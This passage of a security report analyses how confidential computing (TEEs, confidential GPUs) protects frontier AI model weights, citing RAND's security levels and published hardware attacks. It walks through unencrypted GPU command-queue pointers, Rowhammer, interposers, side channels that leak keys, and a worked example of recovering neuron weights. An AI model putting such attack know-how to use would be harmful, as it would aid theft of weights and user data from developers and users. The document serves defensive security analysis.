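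It is unclear whether Nvidia has closed the gap. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, Nvidia's post about Blackwell, describes an attestation service that checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements. This does not prove that both came from the same machine, and the post does not mention a test for that, so a model owner who relies on the service would need to ask whether one exists. Trusted I/O could also help, because the CPU's trusted software would verify the attached device itself, but an attacker who forged the CPU's report could falsely claim that it had done so.

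### The MLSys study

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, presented the most detailed outside examination of Nvidia's system at the MLSys conference in 2026. Much of the system is closed, so they modified the open parts of Nvidia's driver, intercepted calls to encryption libraries and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. They tested one H100 at a time, attached to a CVM on an AMD server, and found six paths by which data move between the CVM and the GPU:

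| Path | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | The contents are encrypted, but the queue information around them is not |
| Memory transfers through that processor | The time taken reveals the approximate size |
| Reports of memory errors | The host can see when a new error arrives |
| Moving memory pages between CPU and GPU | One set-up channel has unprotected queue pointers, though its commands are signed |
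| Erasing GPU memory | The host can read the commands and alter the signal that reports completion |
| CUDA, Nvidia's system for running GPU programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The command queue is the most serious case. A host can find it by searching memory in steps of 4,096 bytes for a table whose first entry is the table's own address. The table leads to the queue, whose unencrypted pointers show which command comes next. The host might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands by changing these pointers, even though it cannot read or forge the commands' contents. The researchers recommend encrypting this information too.

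In 4,394 timed transfer operations through the control processor over the life of one CVM, transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. This difference could help a host infer what kind of work the GPU is doing, but it does not reveal the data.

The researchers did not extract any weights or session keys. They found that Nvidia had added encryption to software never designed for a hostile host, and had missed some of the surrounding information. CUDA, which carries the weights, was the path they could examine least. They saw it request the right kinds of keys and inferred that it should encrypt weights before sending them, but could not confirm how it handles every piece of data. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

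### Rowhammer on GPUs

Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory, also works on some GPUs. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated it on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. GPUBreach, a 2026 attack on the same type of memory, flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which let an ordinary GPU program read and change other programs' data on the card.

Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use HBM instead. The Toronto team's 2025 tests produced no flips on an A100, which has an older form of HBM. The H100's newer HBM3 corrects some errors inside the memory chips, which makes useful flips harder to produce. But failed tests on one older GPU are weak evidence that HBM is immune, and GPUBreach provides little evidence either way about the H100.

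Confidential mode also makes Rowhammer harder to use. The attacker has to run a program on the victim's GPU, and Nvidia assigns each confidential GPU to a single CVM. Neither the hypervisor nor another customer's virtual machine can run programs there. Rowhammer would be a greater risk if the model's owner let customers run their own GPU code inside the CVM that holds the weights.

### Other AI accelerators

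Model developers also use chips from other companies. A survey of public documentation by the policy blogger elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, found that only Nvidia appeared to offer confidential computing on the accelerator itself:

- **Google's TPUs.** The seventh generation has secure start-up and a built-in root of trust, but a Google representative confirmed at an October 2025 workshop that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing.
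- **Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia.** Amazon isolates the server with its Nitro system and can attest the software before releasing a model key. The chips have no protected mode comparable to Nvidia's.
- **AMD's Instinct GPUs.** These can join an SEV-SNP machine's protected domain through AMD's version of trusted I/O, which encrypts the link. The GPU has no protected environment of its own.

Nvidia's H100 blocks the host from its memory and can prove to a customer that it is doing so. This difference from Google's and Amazon's chips matters more than their lack of on-chip memory encryption, which the blog lists as a shortcoming, because the H100 does not encrypt its HBM either. A developer that runs one model on several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does with Trainium, Inferentia, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, cannot count on the H100's protection for every copy of the weights.

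## Protecting frontier model weights from a well-resourced state

How much protection a model's weights need depends on who might try to steal them. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, could be a target for an intelligence agency with far more people, money and legal power than the university teams that developed the published attacks on TEEs.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

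In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, divided attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) and defined a security level (SL) to match each. A system at SL4, for example, can probably stop most operations of class OC4. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, kept the same classes for a later RAND report, with these rough upper limits:

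| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | State agency, standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Leading state, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

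Insiders belong to OC3 because of their access, although they have much less money than a syndicate. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a few OC5 operations.

RAND consulted more than 30 experts, who agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights. It appears in the list of measures for SL4, with three conditions:

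- The TEE includes protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates inside the TEE, which is the only place that stores it.
- The TEE runs only signed code that auditors have checked in advance, and this code outputs nothing except the model's answers.

RAND noted in 2024 that confidential GPUs did not meet the first condition. They still don't, and neither do the CPUs they depend on. A developer that runs a model on today's TEEs therefore falls short of RAND's description of SL4, even with every patch installed.

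For SL5, RAND offers a choice between storing weights on a completely isolated network and storing them in a sealed device that answers requests and allows limited fine-tuning but has no command that outputs the weights. RAND knew of no such device and wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

The levels summarise expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

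### Later work on SL5

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned RAND's highest security level, SL5, into a draft standard. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft focuses on measures that need years of preparation. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though according to the draft, contributing does not imply endorsement.

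The draft describes a network with no outside connections. The weights stay within it in "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated groups of machines in a single building and are unrelated to SGX enclaves. The machines run only tested and signed code. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so that copying the weights out would take too long even if every other defence failed. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

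Thiergart and colleagues also want AI chips that protect weights from a compromised host and from physical tampering. They find that current products fall short, partly because Nvidia's Blackwell relies on the CPU's TEE to isolate memory and verify code. These products also don't prevent "composition attacks", in which a host combines operations that are harmless on their own. For example, one permitted operation might multiply the weights by a matrix that picks out a single value, and another might return the result. Repeating this would reveal the weights one at a time.

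One possible answer is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the CPU from the trusted computing base and checks the order in which an AI chip carries out its tasks. Another is to allow only large, pre-assembled operations that auditors have checked as a whole. Chip makers need years to add security features, so developers would have to request them well in advance.

The draft is mainly meant for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research, when a model might be worth more inside the company than as a product. A model that serves the public has to be reachable from the internet, so it cannot run on the isolated network, and TEEs matter more for protecting it.

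### Developers' plans for TEEs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design for protecting model weights in which a small program in a TEE uses attestation to obtain a key, decrypts the weights and runs the model. This would let a developer use a cloud company's machines without sharing the weights with that company. The developer could also place models closer to users or in customers' own data centres. For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a developer might protect the weights from the start of training, so that even its own staff cannot read them directly.

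Much depends on where the developer keeps the key, and there are three options:

1. **The cloud company's key service.** This is the most convenient option. However, an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit one access policy and decrypt the weights without breaking the TEE.
2. **The developer's own server.** Editing a policy in the cloud no longer helps the attacker, but the developer has to build a secure key service and check attestation reports correctly.
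3. **A key service inside the TEE.** RAND's second condition effectively requires this. Some TEEs have no suitable permanent storage, so the service may have to run continuously and keep the key in encrypted memory.

The third option still exposes the key to attacks such as Mior that read a CVM's memory. A large service also runs on many machines, so the key has to pass from one TEE to another. If machines receive the key based on attestation, an attacker with a forged report can still obtain it.

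In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote that the cloud company must guarantee that nobody has compromised the hardware's root of trust, for example by leaking its private key. WireTap and TEE.fail appeared within five months, and BadFuse the following year. A cloud company cannot easily guarantee this for a processor whose history it does not know, and its guarantee gives little assurance if the company is itself the suspected attacker.

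*Confidential Inference Systems* is a design and a threat analysis, so it is not evidence that Anthropic already runs its models this way. The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. It describes these clouds as an important step towards SL5, because anyone stealing the weights would have to break the same protections that keep users' queries private. But a single break could then expose both the queries and the weights.

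### What a state can add to the published attacks

The equipment cost about $10 for BadRAM, about $50 for Battering RAM, $159 for DDRop and less than $1,000 for TEE.fail. All four fit within the budget RAND assigns to an amateur attacker, but that budget covers a whole operation, and these prices exclude the specialists' labour.

Most amateurs cannot open a server in a data centre or control its hypervisor. A state has several ways to do both, and some abilities that university teams lack. RAND gives historical examples of each:

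| Capability | Documented example | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed flaws | The NSA knew by 1974 of a powerful code-breaking method that became public in the late 1980s | A state has an unpublished attack on a current TEE |
| Chip-level probing | Attackers have opened chips' packaging and used lasers to disturb transistors | A state can extract keys from the newest server processors |
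| Supply-chain access | The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG and weakened its cipher machines | A state has altered processors or memory bound for AI data centres |
| Insiders | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade | A state has recruited staff who handle servers that hold weights |
| Power over its own territory | Soldiers broke into data centres across Myanmar during the 2021 coup | A state would force a cloud company to help attack a TEE |

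None of the documented examples involved a TEE that held model weights, and some inferences from them are much better supported than others. Within about 13 months, academic teams published five ways to corrupt AMD's protections during start-up. Agencies with larger staffs and no duty to publish have probably found flaws of their own. Downfall stayed unpublished for almost a year after its discoverers reported it, and a state could keep such a flaw secret for longer.

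Chip-level probing is less certain. Opening a GPU's package to reach its memory would probably destroy the chip. A state could buy many identical chips to practise on, but the weights disappear from memory soon after the chip loses power. Keys in a processor's fuses survive a loss of power, so they are a better target for this kind of attack.

The public record probably understates what states can do. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of a known theft through a broken TEE is therefore only weak evidence that no state can carry one out.

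A state would not have to attack the TEE if another route were easier. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, extortion and finding a less protected copy. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that weights are still sometimes stored on researchers' own laptops. A customer can also train another model to imitate the protected model's answers, which a TEE does not prevent.

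A rival might also prefer to steal the methods behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Employees know these methods, and the experts in that study considered espionage through human sources the most serious threat to that knowledge.

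### A terabyte of weights and a 32-byte key

A trillion parameters at one byte each fill 1 terabyte. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of mid-2025 at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. A 256-bit key that decrypts the whole file takes up only 32 bytes, however large the model is. The difference matters most when an attacker can extract data only slowly:

| Rate of extraction | 1 TB of weights | 32-byte key |
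|---|---|---|
| One byte every 1.3 seconds, as in Heracles | About 41,000 years | 42 seconds |
| 400 KB an hour, an example RAND gives for SL3 | About 285 years | 0.3 seconds |
| 5% of the weights a year, an example RAND gives for SL4 | 20 years | 0.02 seconds |
| An unrestricted 10-gigabit network connection | 13 minutes | Almost nothing |

The Heracles figures are only illustrative, because that attack also needs the guest to write the secret to memory in small steps. RAND reaches the same conclusion about side channels in general. Many experts consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through side channels, but a key that decrypts the weights is a realistic target.

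A stolen key is useful only to someone who also has the encrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow a developer to keep the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage, assuming that nobody can decrypt it without the key. An attacker who copies the file then needs only the key, which even a slow side channel can leak. If the only encrypted copies are behind a strict limit on outgoing data, an attacker who has the key still has to get a terabyte of encrypted weights past that limit.

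The two thefts can also happen years apart. Someone might copy the encrypted file today and wait for a new attack on the TEE to reveal the key. The developer could re-encrypt its own copy under a new key, but the old key would still decrypt the stolen copy.

A thief may also need less than the full terabyte. RAND notes that models still perform well with four bits per parameter, which would halve the size in this example. Many models contain separate "expert" parts, and stealing some of them might be enough to gain dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size. In the SL4 example, copying 100 gigabytes would take two years instead of 20.

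RAND would allow up to 50 gigabytes to leave an isolated SL5 network each month, so 100 gigabytes could leave in two months. It would also require several people to review and approve each transfer, and this protection depends heavily on the reviewers noticing what each transfer contains.

Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic supports using the limits to protect the weights themselves, but they would have to be thousands of times stricter to delay the theft of a key by even an hour.

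### Attacks on neural networks inside TEEs

Some researchers have attacked protected neural networks directly instead of looking for a key. HyperTheft uses the ciphertext side channel to target the weights, and CipherSteal uses it to target the inputs. AMD's ciphertext hiding should stop a hypervisor from exploiting this channel, but not an interposer.

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes a different attack that recovers weights from the memory addresses a program uses. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. Some software computes this function with different code for different ranges of the result, and the host can see which code runs.

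Suppose a neuron has one input x, weight w and bias b, and the software switches to different code when wx + b reaches 0 and again when it reaches 1. An attacker who can choose x tries many values and finds the switches at x = 2 and x = 4. This gives two equations:

2w + b = 0 and 4w + b = 1

Subtracting one from the other gives w = 0.5, so b = −1. Real neurons have many inputs, but an attacker can vary them one at a time.

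The attack outperformed an older method that uses only a model's outputs and needs around 100 queries per parameter in simple networks. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would require 100 trillion queries. Even with one query per parameter and 1,000 queries a second, recovering all the parameters would take about 32 years. Large models also do most of their computation on GPUs, where the host cannot trace each memory access as it can on a CPU.

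Extracting weights through physical measurements is similarly difficult. BarraCUDA recovered weights from small GPUs designed for devices outside data centres. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) describes extracting weights from power measurements, in its subtitle, as "harder than you think". An encryption program uses the same short key repeatedly, so an attacker can combine many measurements to find a few bytes, but a large model can have a trillion values to recover, and a GPU processes thousands of them at once.

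These attacks show that a TEE can leak the weights of a network it protects, but not that anyone could copy a frontier model this way. Users' inputs are much more exposed because they are short. TDXRay, for example, recovered prompts to a language model from single traces.

### The developer's own guarded site

A developer that owns its data centre can treat the TEE as one defence among several. If the TEE is not breached, an intruder who takes over the hypervisor cannot read the weights, and neither can an administrator with no physical access to the servers. Attestation also works better here, because the developer knows which processors it owns and can refuse all others.

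An attacker who breaks the TEE still has to get the weights out of the building. RAND asks for four independent layers of security at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. A strict limit on outgoing data might stop a remote attacker from copying more than a small part of the weights, even if breaking the TEE exposes them inside the site.

Guards and locked rooms also make interposers harder to install, but they cannot undo tampering that happened before delivery. Thiergart and colleagues recommend inspecting critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. An X-ray could reveal an added circuit board, but not that someone had used BadFuse to read the processor's root seed and kept a copy.

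Insiders remain a threat because some must have access to the site. The draft standard requires two authorised people to be present in the protected areas at all times. This makes tampering harder, although a state with years to prepare might recruit both.

### A rented cloud

A cloud company controls the building, the hypervisor and the timing of firmware updates. If the TEE is secure, neither the company's administrators nor an attacker who breaks into its management software can read the weights. A court order for stored data would produce only the encrypted file.

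If a trusted execution environment fails in the cloud, it does more damage than a failure on the developer's own site. The encrypted weights may already be in the cloud company's storage, so a thief may need only the key. The network also carries many customers' traffic, which makes it harder to enforce a strict limit on outgoing data, and the developer might never learn of the theft.

RAND suspects that a standard cloud service cannot meet its SL4 requirements for storing weights, which include physically separate machines in a room with no untrusted devices and a hardware limit on all outgoing data. RAND thinks a specialised service might meet them, but the developer would then pay the cloud company for much the same physical protection as it would need at its own site.

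The developer can still control when it releases the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service for the riskiest models offline except when a machine needs to load the weights, and recording every use. An attacker with a forged attestation would then have to act while the service was available, and an unexpected request might reveal the attempt. These measures do not help if the attacker reads the key or the weights from a genuine machine after it has loaded them.

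Security also depends heavily on where the cloud company is based, because a government may be able to compel even a reputable company to cooperate. RAND warns that weights will be significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil.

### A data centre under a rival state's jurisdiction

In this setting, the attacker can control the building, its staff, the power supply and the delivery of new hardware. It can install interposers without breaking in, delay firmware updates and keep a server for as long as it needs.

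A TEE would still protect the weights from local criminals and employees who act alone. The state would have to mount a technical operation instead of ordering an administrator to copy a file. If that took a year, the stolen model might be less valuable by the time the state could use it. But a state that had already prepared an attack on the same type of server might need much less time.

Installing an interposer normally requires shutting down the server, which the state could disguise as a power cut. When the server restarted, it would need the developer to release the model key again. The developer could refuse after any unexplained interruption, but its customers would then lose access after every genuine power cut.

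If the TEE failed, the developer would have no guards or network limits of its own to keep the state from taking the weights. It might not notice the failure, because DDRop's attack on a victim's debug setting leaves the victim's attestation unchanged. The loss would be permanent, since ending the contract or refusing further keys would not delete copies the state had already made.

elsiejang1 connects confidential computing with potential export regimes, in which TEEs might keep weights secure. A government could, for example, allow a company to run a model abroad only inside a TEE. Such a rule could help against theft by a foreign business partner. The published attacks give little reason to rely on it against the state where the servers are, at least for a model that needs SL4 or SL5.

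A data centre in a friendly country is less risky, but the developer would still depend on that country's government and on whoever runs the site. The same applies to weights installed on a customer's premises, one of the uses Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose.

### Whether TEEs lead to riskier deployments

TEEs close many of the easier routes to the weights. An attacker who controls the hypervisor, or a dishonest administrator, can copy the memory of an unprotected virtual machine, but needs an unpatched flaw, physical access or a stolen key if the machine runs in a TEE. Even when a state can get past a TEE, the attack takes up specialists' time and may expose a flaw the state wanted to keep secret. These are good reasons for a developer that has already decided to use a cloud to turn the protection on.

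A developer might put weights in places it would have avoided without a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic present the ability to run models on cloud companies' and customers' machines as one of the main benefits of TEEs. Each new site adds risk because it gives a state another building to enter and more employees to recruit.

An example with invented numbers shows how the benefit could disappear. Suppose an unprotected site has a 10% chance of losing the weights in a year, and a TEE reduces this to 2%. If the developer stays at one site, the TEE removes most of the risk. If it expands to six sites with independent risks, the chance that at least one loses the weights is

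1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11.4%

which is slightly worse than the single unprotected site. The real numbers are unknown, and a state would also choose the weakest site instead of attacking one at random.

A developer can avoid this mistake by asking whether it would still accept a site if the TEE there failed on the first day. It could reasonably accept a guarded site with strict limits on outgoing data, but not a data centre controlled by a rival state, where nothing else would protect the weights.
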